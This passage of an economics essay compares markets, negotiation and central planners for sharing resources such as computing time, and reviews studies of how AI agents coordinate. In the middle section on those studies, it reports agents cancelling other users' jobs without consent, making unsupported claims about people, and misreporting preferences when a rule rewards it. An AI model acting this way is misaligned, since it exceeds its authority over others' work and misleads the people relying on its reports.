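Power plants pose the same difficulty as C's four-hour job, because each one either starts or stays off, and sometimes no price covers the starting cost of every plant the best plan needs. PJM then pays extra to any plant that would otherwise lose money and spreads the cost over customers. Lange hoped that computers would be especially useful for long-term investment, but Hogan considers PJM's market for future generating capacity much harder to design than its market for immediate power. Nobody can yet observe that capacity or know which lines will be congested,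 so PJM has to rely on engineering judgement and an estimate of what a new plant would cost.

### Advertising: an auction run by a platform

*Agent Exchange* took as its model the real-time auctions for online advertisements, which start when someone opens a web page. An exchange sends bidders a description of the advertising space and some information about the viewer, then picks a winner from the prices and advertisements that their software sends back. An auction suits this task because one advertiser may know that the viewer recently looked at its shoes, a fact it would rather not share with a planner or a rival. Each space is also worth too little to negotiate over, and it loses its value once the page has loaded.

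The exchange decides what information bidders receive and how much the winner pays. In 2019 Google's exchange stopped charging winners the second-highest bid and began charging them their own bid. Suppose an ad space is worth 9 to A and 7 to B. Under the old rule, A could safely bid 9 and pay 7. Under the new one, A has to guess how far below 9 it can bid without losing.

Many advertisers now leave that guesswork to the platform. They give Google a budget and a target, such as a maximum cost per sale, and Google's software chooses each bid. This resembles central planning, since advertisers report their aims and the platform decides what to buy for them. Rival advertisers still compete through prices, but the same company may both run the auction and bid on a customer's behalf. This saves the customer effort, but the platform's interest in higher revenue may affect the bids.

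Website owners also sell some advertising space through negotiated deals, often for a large campaign with agreed dates and prices. As with electricity, the parties bargain over lasting commitments and use an automatic auction for the rest.

### Computing clusters: a planner with a budget

The closest existing case to the ten hours is a cluster, a large group of computers that many users share. Abhishek Verma and colleagues at Google described the company's scheduler, Borg, in 2015. Users submit jobs and state each one's priority and how much processing power and memory it needs. Borg looks for machines with enough room, scores them and assigns the work. It can stop a low-priority job to make room for a more important one.

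This kind of direction is possible because the teams share an employer. An auction for every job would add little if Google already knew which services mattered most, and a single program can fit jobs of different shapes onto machines with less waste. But teams inside one company still have reasons to exaggerate how much their jobs matter, and if high priority were free, everyone would ask for it. Borg therefore admits a job only if its team has enough quota. Quota is an allowance of resources at a given priority for a period of months, and it costs the team more at high priority.

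Users also request more capacity than their jobs turn out to need. Borg measures what each job uses and lends the rest to jobs that can be interrupted. About a fifth of the work in a typical cluster ran on capacity recovered this way. A seller in an outside market usually could not take back hours that A had bought and left idle, so measurement gives the internal planner an advantage.

Google also tried an internal market, which Murray Stokely and colleagues described in 2009. Teams bid for quotas of computing capacity in several clusters. A program set higher starting prices where machines were busier, then raised prices until demand matched supply. Some teams moved to less crowded clusters, while others paid large premiums to avoid redesigning their software. The auctions covered long-term quotas because teams can respond to prices over several months, but not at the moment a job needs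 a machine. Google could therefore use prices to divide capacity between teams and a planner to assign each job to a machine.

### Which tasks suit which arrangement

A critic could object that "a mixture" predicts nothing. If a firm does a task itself, a defender can say that planning was cheaper, and if the firm later buys the service, that costs changed. The theory is useful only if people can use it to predict which arrangement suits a task from features they can observe beforehand. Coase's argument and the three existing systems suggest the following.

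| Feature of the task | Arrangement it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One user's choice immediately affects what others can do | Central planning | Power flows on a shared grid |
| Users have one principal, and a centre can measure their needs | Central planning | Jobs in a company's cluster |
| The buyer cannot specify the work in advance | Central planning within a firm | An employee with changing duties |
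| Many rivals want a simple item and know privately what it is worth to them | Prices | Advertising space |
| A few parties need lasting terms that differ from deal to deal | Bargaining | Long-term electricity contracts |

A task with features from several rows should get a layered arrangement. Electricity, for example, has a shared grid and rival owners, so a central program plans the flows using the owners' offers. Hogan objected to contract paths before regulators adopted them, warning that trades on a grid interfere with one another, and the system later failed for that reason.

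These features favour an auction for the ten hours if A, B and C work for rival firms and can use any number of hours. If C's job needs a block of four hours or slows A's work, a central program should choose the split, using bids from all three. If one company owns all three agents, the company should use a scheduler and perhaps charge for priority.

The theory also predicts that if AI agents mainly make contracts cheaper, firms will first outsource tasks whose results are easy to specify and check, and keep work that changes from day to day. If agents mainly improve how firms direct work internally, firms will bring even the easily specified tasks back inside. Researchers could test this better by tracking which tasks firms buy from others than by counting employees.

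Coase's claim that competition produces the right mix is a weaker part of his account. PJM's single price lasted a year despite its faults, after most market participants had voted for it and a regulator had approved it. An advertising platform may choose the auction that earns it the most, even if another would create more value for advertisers and websites. The features in the table indicate which arrangement would be efficient, but whoever controls the market may prefer a different one.

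## Can a planner obtain the knowledge it needs?

Nobody can measure what an hour of computing time is worth to A, so a planner dividing the ten hours has to learn it from A. Hayek thought a planner for a whole economy would have the same trouble with almost every figure it needed.

His objection combines several claims, and AI affects them differently. A planner could fail because it cannot compute a plan before conditions change, because nobody can turn local know-how into data, because people misreport what they know, or because some of the knowledge does not exist until people trade. Ova reduces these to two problems and argues that anyone who replaces prices with a central plan will face at least one of them. The planner will be unable to solve the planning problem exactly before its data go out of date, or unable to learn people's true preferences and costs without making them spend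 from a limited budget. Ova thinks the computing problem is a weaker objection than many critics of planning believe, but that no hardware can solve the second problem. But the second problem combines know-how, honesty and discovery, and a planner could solve one of these without solving the others.

### Computing the plan in time

The plan for the ten hours had six quantities. A plan for a national economy would need a quantity for every combination of product, place, date and possible circumstance, and Ova estimates that there are at least ten billion such combinations. Gosplan handled about twelve million items a year.

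If all these quantities can vary smoothly, the planner must solve a linear programme. With *N* quantities, older methods need about *N* to the power of 3.5 operations, and the best one Ova cites needs about *N* to the power of 2.37. On a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, a plan with ten billion quantities would take about three billion years with the older methods and about six days with the best one.

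The six-day estimate may already be out of date. The exponent 2.37 comes from the time it takes to multiply large matrices, and in October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowers it to about 2.25, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). If linear programming sped up to match, computing the plan would take about nine hours, although other steps in the calculation may limit the gain. In November OpenAI also found an algorithm for linear programmes whose number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are, not on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

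OpenAI's solution to the other problem, which Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) also covers, shows a limit of the simplex method. This widely used method treats the possible plans as a many-sided shape and moves along its edges from corner to corner. Some shapes have corners so far apart that every route between them takes an unmanageable number of steps. But mathematicians have known since the 1970s that the method can be very slow in contrived cases, which rarely come up in practice.

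*Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) cites a projection by the computer scientist Paul Cockshott that a supercomputer could produce a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. Cockshott extrapolated this from test economies with few variables. Hayek had in mind planning detailed enough to tell individual firms what to do, but Dapprich's own planning model sets only totals for each sector.

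#### When choices are all or nothing

Linear programming assumes that the planner can split every quantity. If C's job must get either four hours or none, the planner has two cases to compare. With a hundred such jobs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Good software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed plan reaches a given value, but a fast method for finding such plans would also give fast methods for solving every other problem whose answers are quick to check. No one knows whether such a method exists; this is the P versus NP question. Ova considers these indivisible choices a much better argument against planners than the number of products.

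In October 2026 AI models overturned a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about 3-SAT. This is the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve it always grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another.

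A planner gains almost nothing from this. The running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so P versus NP stays open. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the algorithm offers nothing new for Subset Sum, which resembles choosing jobs that exactly fill the available hours, or for the Travelling Salesman problem of finding the shortest delivery route. Translating either problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow also predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the search methods practical solvers already use.

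Those practical methods are the better reason for optimism about planning. Gruhn (2026) points out in *NP-overrated* that existing software often finds schedules and routes and proves they are the best possible. Gruhn cites an estimate that better algorithms and hardware made such software 450 billion times faster between 1991 and 2015. PJM's program does this kind of scheduling every day when it selects which power plants to start. Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real-world problems that still need a proof that P equals NP.

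Traders don't find the perfect plan either. Ova concedes this and describes a market as a very large number of local approximations. A planner therefore only has to come closer to the best plan than the market would. Computing speed no longer seems a serious obstacle to planning a firm's computing cluster or a regional power grid. But nobody has shown that a planner can work out a plan for a whole economy, in Hayek's level of detail, fast enough.

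### Turning local know-how into data

A central planner needs data as well as computing power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig base their case for central control on the claim that AI can record tacit knowledge and pass it to a headquarters. They add that AI finds patterns no person could list, such as signs of fraud spread over many transactions. If finding these patterns requires pooled data, a central planner may know things that no shopkeeper knew.

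In passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023), Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela object that a theorist who assumes perfect knowledge and an unchanging world has assumed the problem away. They distinguish information, which people can write down without any market, from economic knowledge, which people keep producing as they trade. An engineer can list many ways to build a railway, but in their view only market prices can show which are worth using.

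Dapprich and Greenwood reply that optimisation can do this sorting too, because a planner can start from a long list of workable methods and the best plan will use only the economical ones. Kantorovich's plan did this when it matched machines to kinds of wood. Their reply answers the claim about sorting, but leaves open who adds new methods to the list.

The economist Lynne Kiesling, who writes the blog Knowledge Problem, distinguishes knowledge, which consists of perceiving, interpreting and judging, from data, which are what remains after people have acted on their judgement. She quotes Stephen Phelan, who argues that a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it has no preference between outcomes until a person gives it one. That is true of A, whose figure of 9 depends on its principal's priorities. But once A has those priorities, it can judge many new situations by itself. Kiesling's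 argument therefore shows that a planner needs to learn what people want, but not that it is unable to.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, called "AI socialism" a superficial answer to Hayek in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He quoted Hayek's remark that some knowledge cannot by its nature enter into statistics, and concluded that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with such knowledge. This inference looks weak, because Hayek's complaint was that statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a language model can read every message and invoice separately.

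Acemoglu's argument about power is much stronger. A planner with better knowledge will not necessarily use it to benefit the people who supplied it. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and he used it to take as much grain as possible while five million people starved. Acemoglu also worries that a few AI companies are centralising information within market economies, and he wants regulation to prevent that.

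In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli shifts the argument from knowledge to the kinds of agents an economy contains. A speed camera is active, because it does one thing when a condition holds. A chess program is reactive, because it chooses its own moves towards a goal someone else set. People can be proactive, meaning they can set themselves new goals. Martinelli holds that entrepreneurs drive the economy by doing this, and that governments and AI systems are only ever reactive. On this view, a planned economy would lack the proactive agents it needs, however powerful its computers were.

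The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem fit this description, because OpenAI's staff chose the problem. But Martinelli's own entrepreneurs mostly invent intermediate goals, such as buying copper abroad, to make a profit, and an AI agent told to make a profit could do that too. And if AI can't set new goals, A, B and C won't gain the ability by trading with one another, so new goals would have to come from their principals under either arrangement. The argument is a good reason to leave people free to start projects that no plan includes, but it gives little guidance on how the agents working for them should share computing time.

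#### When the local expert is software

Hayek's shipper could not hand over everything he knew about half-empty ships, but the operator of an AI agent can copy the agent's weights, instructions, notes and messages. A planner with A's files could run its own copy of A and ask what A would do with a fifth hour. The planner wouldn't need to reduce A's know-how to statistics, or even understand it.

The planner would still need constant updates, because a copy made in the morning lacks any message that arrives in the afternoon. A's principal could also refuse to share the files. These problems of speed and consent differ from Hayek's point about tacit knowledge, which was that even a willing expert could not put it into words.

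The gap in knowledge between an agent and its principal is more lasting. Suppose A's principal has said only that a job should be finished by morning. The figure 9 is then A's guess about how much a delay would matter, and a perfect copy of A would contain the same guess. Interviewing the principal doesn't always help, as the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal showed. People may not even know what they want until they face a choice. Ova makes this point about surveys, which ask people what they want without making them give anything up to get it.

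This gap causes trouble in markets as well, since an agent that misjudges its principal will also bid too much. But in a market, A's principal would have to pay 20 for four hours of work that could have waited, and the bill could prompt it to correct its instructions. A planner gives principals this feedback only if it charges for the hours.

### Getting honest reports

Now suppose every agent knows exactly what its principal wants, and the planner gives away the ten hours for free. If everyone reports honestly, C gets two hours, worth 10 to it. But C can claim that its first four hours are worth 8 each instead of 5. C then ranks above B, so the planner gives four hours to A, four to C and two to B. C's hours are then worth 20 to it, but the total value falls from 74 to 70.

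A and B have the same reason to exaggerate. Once all three do it, their reports carry no information, and the planner might as well split the hours equally, which also yields 70. Ova describes this as cheap talk, meaning that agents give up nothing by sending a message. Everyone therefore exaggerates when a higher claim brings more resources.

The usual remedy is to charge each agent for the loss it causes the others. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. William Vickrey found the principle for auctions, and Clarke and Groves later used it for public goods such as the shared dataset. Without C, A and B would use all ten hours, getting 64 from their urgent work and 6 from two hours of A's less urgent work, or 70 in total. If C takes two hours, A and B get 64, so C pays 6 for hours worth 10 to it and gains 4. If C lies and takes four hours, A and B get 50, so C pays 20 for hours worth 20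 to it and gains nothing.

The same calculation gives the charges for A and B when everyone is honest.

| Agent | Hours | Value to the agent | Charge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| B | 4 | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

C does best by reporting its true values, whatever A and B report. Its gain equals its own value plus the value A and B report for their hours, minus the 70 they would have had without C. C cannot change the 70, so it gains most from the plan with the highest total, which is the plan the planner will look for if C reports truthfully. An agent still has to recognise this, and one of the two models in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction mostly failed to.

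#### What the charges cost

The three agents pay 36 in total, compared with 50 in the auction, so whoever supplied the hours earns less. They also pay different rates (3.5 per hour for A, 4 for B and 3 for C), which B may think unfair. If the agents themselves owned the hours and could refuse to take part, the rule could lose money, for the reasons Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

A also gives up the privacy it had in the auction, and if the planner's records leak, A will negotiate at a disadvantage the next day.

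Working out the charges also brings back the computing problem. The planner has to solve for the best plan once with everyone included and once more for each agent, leaving that agent out, so a hundred agents require 101 plans. The guarantee of honesty also depends on finding the best plan each time. If the choices are indivisible and the software stops at a plan that is good but not the best, an agent may be able to get a plan it prefers by misreporting.

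The rule also protects the planner only against agents that lie separately. Suppose all three agree to report that their less urgent work is worth nothing. The allocation stays the same, but the charges for A, B and C fall to 10, 10 and 0, or 20 in total.

#### Whether a charge is a price

Ova argues that a planner who charges agents for their reports has reinvented the price. The charges share an important feature with prices, since an agent must give up money to claim more hours. Like prices, they also favour rich principals.

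The arrangement is still central planning by the definitions used here, because nobody chooses a quantity at a posted price. Ova's criticism is therefore a strong objection to Neurath's economy without money but hardly counts against a coordinator that charges its users.

Play money can replace real money only if the users value it. If C receives 30 tokens that expire tonight, it loses nothing by paying 20 of them and has no reason to be honest. If the tokens can also buy hours next week, a lie that costs C tokens tonight leaves it with fewer to spend then. Ova calls this a binding budget constraint.

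If a planner charges nothing, people may have to give up time instead of money. Ova applies an argument by the economist Yoram Barzel to goods sold below the market price. Suppose the ten hours of computing time are free but go to whoever queues for them, and every agent values a minute of its time at 1. The queue for each hour then grows until the wait is five minutes, because demand matches supply at a price of 5. The agents lose waiting time worth 50 in total, as much as they would have paid in the auction, but nobody receives that value.

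A planner might not need charges if it could check agents' reports. Google's scheduler measures what each job uses, and a planner could read an AI agent's instructions and logs. But agents adapt their behavior to whatever the planner checks. Ova recalls the story of the Soviet factory that was rewarded for tonnage and cast one giant nail. If a planner gave tonight's hours to the agents that had been busiest last week, C could run pointless jobs to look busy.

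### Knowledge that appears only when people trade

Even complete and honest records describe only choices people have already made. Ova argues, without claiming a formal proof, that this limitation would eventually defeat an AI planner. The model behind the planner would have learned about preferences and costs from market data, which record what people chose when they had limited money. If the planner replaced the market, people would stop producing those data. The planner's knowledge of the economy would become outdated, and new data would increasingly reflect its own decisions.

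One reply is to keep a market for consumer goods, as Lange did. In the scheme Dapprich and Greenwood describe, people would buy goods with tokens that shops cancel instead of passing on. If apples sell out at 2 tokens, the planner raises the price until demand matches supply, say at 3. It then compares that price with the apples' cost in shadow prices. If the cost is equivalent to only 2 tokens, the planner has more apples grown. The planner keeps receiving new data about what people want, although nobody trades machines or raw materials. Ova would probably see this as a concession, because he thinks Lange's kind of socialism keeps the price mechanism.

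A planner could also run experiments, such as letting a small random sample of users trade every month and applying what it learned to everyone else. And some of the data it needs doesn't come from markets. Kantorovich could measure the output of a peeling machine, and an engineer could still do that in an economy without markets.

Ova's argument about the loss of data is much stronger against a planner for the whole economy than against one for a single resource. A coordinator that divides ten hours of computing time among three firms can still get information from markets. It can look up what a cloud provider charges for an hour, and the firms still sell their products to customers who can refuse to buy. Ova makes a similar point about Walmart, which plans internally but has to respond to outside prices.

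New ideas are harder for a planner to handle than changes to old ones. Suppose a fourth agent, D, wants two hours for a kind of work nobody has tried, and its principal thinks each hour will be worth 12. Past data contain nothing about such work, so a planner that relies on forecasts may well refuse. In an auction, D can outbid C. But a planner using Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charges could also give D the hours, without having to judge the idea. D would take C's two hours, pay the 10 they were worth to C, and bear the loss if the idea failed.

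The important feature of this example is that D's principal can risk its own money without anyone's approval. Dapprich and Greenwood admit that the planning schemes they defend do not explain how innovation would work when nobody can own a share of a firm. They suggest rewarding innovators with extra consumer goods, or relying on different social norms. They also suggest that inventors could use shadow prices to see which materials are scarce. Shadow prices would help someone who already wants to invent something, but wouldn't provide the resources to try.

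### What would settle each question

The objection that planning requires too much computing can be tested by giving software a planning problem of realistic size, with all-or-nothing choices and figures that keep changing. The software can calculate an upper limit on what any plan could achieve. If its own plan comes closer to that limit than a market does, and is ready before the figures go out of date, the objection fails for an economy of that size.

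Researchers could test whether local agents' know-how can be transferred by giving a coordinator copies of their files and having both make the same decisions. If the local agents did no better, they would lack the advantage Hayek attributed to the person on the spot, at least where software does the work. Principals would have to judge the results, because a coordinator that repeated an agent's mistakes about its principal would otherwise appear to be right.

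Ova says his argument about honesty would be refuted by a method that reveals what people really value without making them give anything up for it. He thinks such a method would be the most important possible discovery in planning research. Reading an agent's files would not count, because the agent's principal can write anything in them.

Testing the argument about discovery would take a longer experiment. A company could let half of its teams keep trading computing time and put the other half under a planner trained on their past trades. If the planner's allocations became steadily worse than those of the teams still trading, and were worst for kinds of work that began after the trading stopped, Ova would be right about the loss of data. If a small sample of trades prevented the decline, a planner would need only a small market to learn from.

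## How AI agents perform under each arrangement

Current AI agents often make basic mistakes. They wait for one another, place orders before reading their messages, and crowd onto one server while another sits idle. The arguments for prices, bargaining and planning mostly depend on agents understanding the rules and acting on what they know. An arrangement that is efficient in theory may do badly with real agents, and several research groups have begun to measure the shortfall.

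### One coordinator or one agent per user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The study ran up to five models through 77 scenarios in four settings, usually 20 times each. Some teams could exchange messages, while "silent" teams could not.

In the setting closest to the ten hours, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The researchers tell their agents what each job is for and what would happen if it failed, but they don't give its value as a number. Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a hidden value and scored each group by the total value of the jobs it finished, as a share of the total that the best plan within the budget would achieve.

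In one scenario, Nadia has 40 test runs for a launch review on Monday, Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a large job that could wait until Friday. Together the jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Every job starts automatically. At the planned speed, they would use up the budget in a little over five hours with almost nothing finished, because most of them take fifteen hours. Somebody has to stop much of the work early, and any agent can cancel anyone's jobs.

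| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

The coordinator did more than twice as well as the team that could talk. But even the better coordinator lost over a third of the value that a linear programme's perfect plan would achieve. The choice of model mattered about as much as the arrangement, since Sonnet's coordinator scored roughly the same as Opus's team.

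Large teams mostly failed because few of their members did anything. When team size rose from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The teams then spent their budget on jobs that never finished.

Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that cancels another user's less valuable jobs does part of a planner's work without the authority to do so.

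### Clinics, software releases and group orders

The coordinator also did better in the other three settings. In one, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic throughout a morning. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient to another time. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets an appointment by the deadline and the routine patient gets a new one.

When patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, teams came within five percentage points of the coordinator with three of the five models. The gap was usually wider when the facts arrived over two to five calls.

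| Model, with facts spread over several calls | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The coordinator took every call, which helped the planner because nobody had to pass the facts on. Hayek's objection to central planning, that knowledge is scattered, therefore did not apply here. A planner that had to persuade rival organisations to share their calls would not have this advantage.

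Missing facts also explain only part of the gap. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. All the clinic's agents could read shared patient notes, and with four of the five models, teams that couldn't message each other did at least as well as teams that could. Opus 5's teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messaging and 69.5% with it.

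In another setting, four programmers each want a correction added to shared software before a deadline, but the machines that test the code cannot handle them all in time. The coordinator achieved 92% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 93% with Sonnet 5, while teams achieved 81% and 78%. The coordinator nearly always put the most valuable corrections first. When corrections were compared in pairs, teams put the more valuable one first less than half of the time.

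The last setting covers group meals and trips, where one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator's final orders respected this request about twice as often as the teams' did. In at least 94% of completed team orders, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent before it placed the order in only 47% to 67%.

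### How teams caught up

To reduce failures in group orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, then reran cases in which teams had failed. With Opus 5, 73% of these cases succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Letting only one agent place the order made almost no difference.

In the clinic, the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The rate for Sonnet 5's teams rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator.

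For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead with no jobs of its own. When they told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, groups of four and eight did better with the lead than with the coordinator, but groups of sixteen still did better with the coordinator.

These comparisons give the improved teams an advantage. The researchers told the lead to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", but told the coordinator to "Do your best for everyone". They also gave the new clinic rules only to the teams. Better instructions might have helped the coordinator just as much.

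In half of these tests, only the lead could change jobs, which makes it a central planner by the definitions used here. Those tests compare a planner that hears from users directly with one that hears from their agents. The software release provides better evidence for decentralised control. Opus 5's agents reached about 97% of the possible value without a lead once they all knew the release manager's order of priority, although someone with authority had to set that order first.

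### What happens to honest reports

*Worse Together* has no version with prices. The nearest thing is a shared holiday booking in which travellers' payments must add up to the cost, but those payments don't decide who gets a scarce resource.

Users of the computing budget had a clear reason to overstate how important their jobs were, because tokens were free and went to whichever jobs seemed most important. Rosa could have claimed that her experiment was urgent, but she truthfully says in her message that Friday is fine. Paliskara and colleagues wrote all the users' messages in advance, and the coordinator received an accurate summary of them. The coordinator's 64% therefore measures how well it plans when everybody is honest.

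Agents may be dishonest even when their users are honest. In the group orders, the researchers used another AI model to check what agents said about people, and it flagged at least one unsupported claim in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. They did not compare the model's judgements with human ones, and they could not tell whether these claims made the orders worse.

### Free negotiation against a matching rule

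In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) directly tested the honesty of LLM agents. They compared free negotiation with central rules that assign people to places without money, such as pupils to schools. The best known of these rules is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised.

Suppose agents A, B and C each need one of three computers, X, Y and Z, and the computers' owners also have preferences among the agents. Z's owner will accept any of them.

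| Participant | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | X, Y, Z |
| B | X, Y, Z |
| C | Y, X, Z |
| Owner of X | C, B, A |
| Owner of Y | A, C, B |

The agents submit their rankings, and a program applies on their behalf:

1. A and B apply for X, and C applies for Y. X's owner provisionally accepts B and rejects A. Y's owner provisionally accepts C.
2. A applies for Y. Its owner prefers A to C, so C loses its place.
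3. C applies for X. Its owner prefers C to B, so B loses its place.
4. B applies for Y, whose owner keeps A, and then gets Z.

A gets Y, B gets Z and C gets X. This assignment is *stable*, meaning that everyone prefers their match to having none, and no agent and owner both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Such a pair would have reason to ignore the assignment. The rule is also strategy-proof for the agents that apply.

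But A and C would both like to swap, and B would be no worse off, so the result is not efficient for the applicants. However, the swap would make the assignment unstable, because X's owner prefers B to A, and B prefers X to Z.

#### Stability and efficiency

Hoshino and colleagues gave five applicants five possible partners. They used five sets of rankings and three scenarios (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and ran each combination 100 times with GPT-5.2 and 100 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In free negotiation, applicants had up to 30 rounds to talk, apply and get an answer. In one version, a program paired applicants with partners at random each round, and in the other, applicants chose whom to approach.

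Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every combination. Negotiation with random pairing never did so in more than 60% of trials. Negotiators who could choose their partners were usually less successful than deferred acceptance, but in three combinations they reached a stable result in 99% or 100% of trials.

The gap in efficiency for the applicants was similar. Letting applicants pick in a random order was efficient in at least 99% of trials, while negotiation with random pairing was efficient in at most 46%. But this picking rule doesn't use the other side's preferences, so its results were often unstable.

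#### Truthful rankings

The agents reported their rankings more honestly than people had in earlier experiments.

| Rule | AI agents who reported truthfully | People who reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | 87% | About 70% |
| Random picking order | 99–100% | 40–60% |

In the example, B's application for X cost A a place without helping B, so the adjusted rule would cancel it. A and C would then both get their first choices. This rule is not fully strategy-proof, and the agents misreported more often under it than under ordinary deferred acceptance, while people misreported less often. The comparison for random picking is less exact because the instructions differed between experiments.

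The agents' honesty was not simply a habit, because they often misreported their preferences under another rule. That rule makes every acceptance final immediately, so applicants can gain by hiding that they want a popular place. The agents that misreported tended to get better matches. A planner should therefore expect AI agents to misreport their preferences when its rules reward it.

A strategy-proof rule doesn't guarantee honesty either. Gemini's agents usually told the truth only 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a more complicated strategy-proof rule. In their reasoning, agents sometimes named a rule and its best strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. Some of their honesty may therefore come from descriptions of these rules in their training data, and they might do worse with an unfamiliar rule.

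Every participant in the experiment knew everyone else's rankings. Hoshino and colleagues chose this because it makes profitable lies easiest to find. This makes the experiment a demanding test of honesty, but it doesn't test what happens when participants have private information. Rankings also don't show how much participants value each option. A planner could learn from them that both A and C want an hour, but not that the hour is worth 9 to one and 5 to the other.

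### Agents that share one goal

A team of agents can do poorly because their goals conflict or simply because the work is divided among them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) rules out the first cause by giving all the agents in a team the same task. The study tested 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work, with the same total computing budget for teams and single agents.

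Whether a team of agents did better than a single agent depended on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a central agent in charge scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. The team's agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a team of agents working independently scored 17.0% and a single agent 56.8%.

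To craft a stone wall in that game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centrally run team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check supplies that everyone could already see, and a third make the wall. The extra messages used up computing budget that the agents needed for thinking.

Across all the tasks, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average. Success rates averaged 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for teams with a central agent and 47.7% for teams whose members talked directly. When agents share a goal, putting one of them in charge seems to make little difference on average, though it can matter a lot for a particular task.

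Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents, 7.8-fold in teams whose members talked directly, and 4.4-fold in teams with a centre that checked their work. These figures are estimates of the extra work that errors caused. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between teams, error growth did not significantly predict success by itself.

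The drawbacks of dividing work should carry over to agents with rival principals, because they also have to use tokens on messages and act on incomplete information. The benefit of central checking carries over less well, because a central agent can compare a claim about a company's revenue with its accounts but has no similar record of how much A values an hour. Kim and colleagues suggest that future work test tasks with several users.

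The two studies also centralise planning differently. The coordinator in *Worse Together* did all the planning alone, so it is closer to the single agent in Kim and colleagues' experiment than to a central agent with helpers. Some of its advantage may come from having everything in one place, and a planner that delegates would lose part of that.

### When agents respond alike

Agents can waste a resource even when they have nothing to disagree about. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to complete on either of two servers. The agents could not send messages or see each other's choices.

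In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round left. The large server could finish six and the small one two, so eight could succeed. The large server had just recovered from a failure. An official report still listed it as unavailable, but every agent saw a record showing that it had completed a job.

The agents received identical instructions and evidence, so each had the same tendency to pick a given server. With four of the five models, all or nearly all the agents chose the large server, so about six jobs succeeded and the small server stood idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the small server, and only 4.88 jobs succeeded on average. If each agent had independently chosen the large server with about 74% probability, the average would have been 7.40.

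Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. When the numbers within a group differed, the average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs with GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. When everyone in a group got the same number, the average was 5.12 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.50 with Gemini. Different numbers had little or no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which kept choosing the large server.

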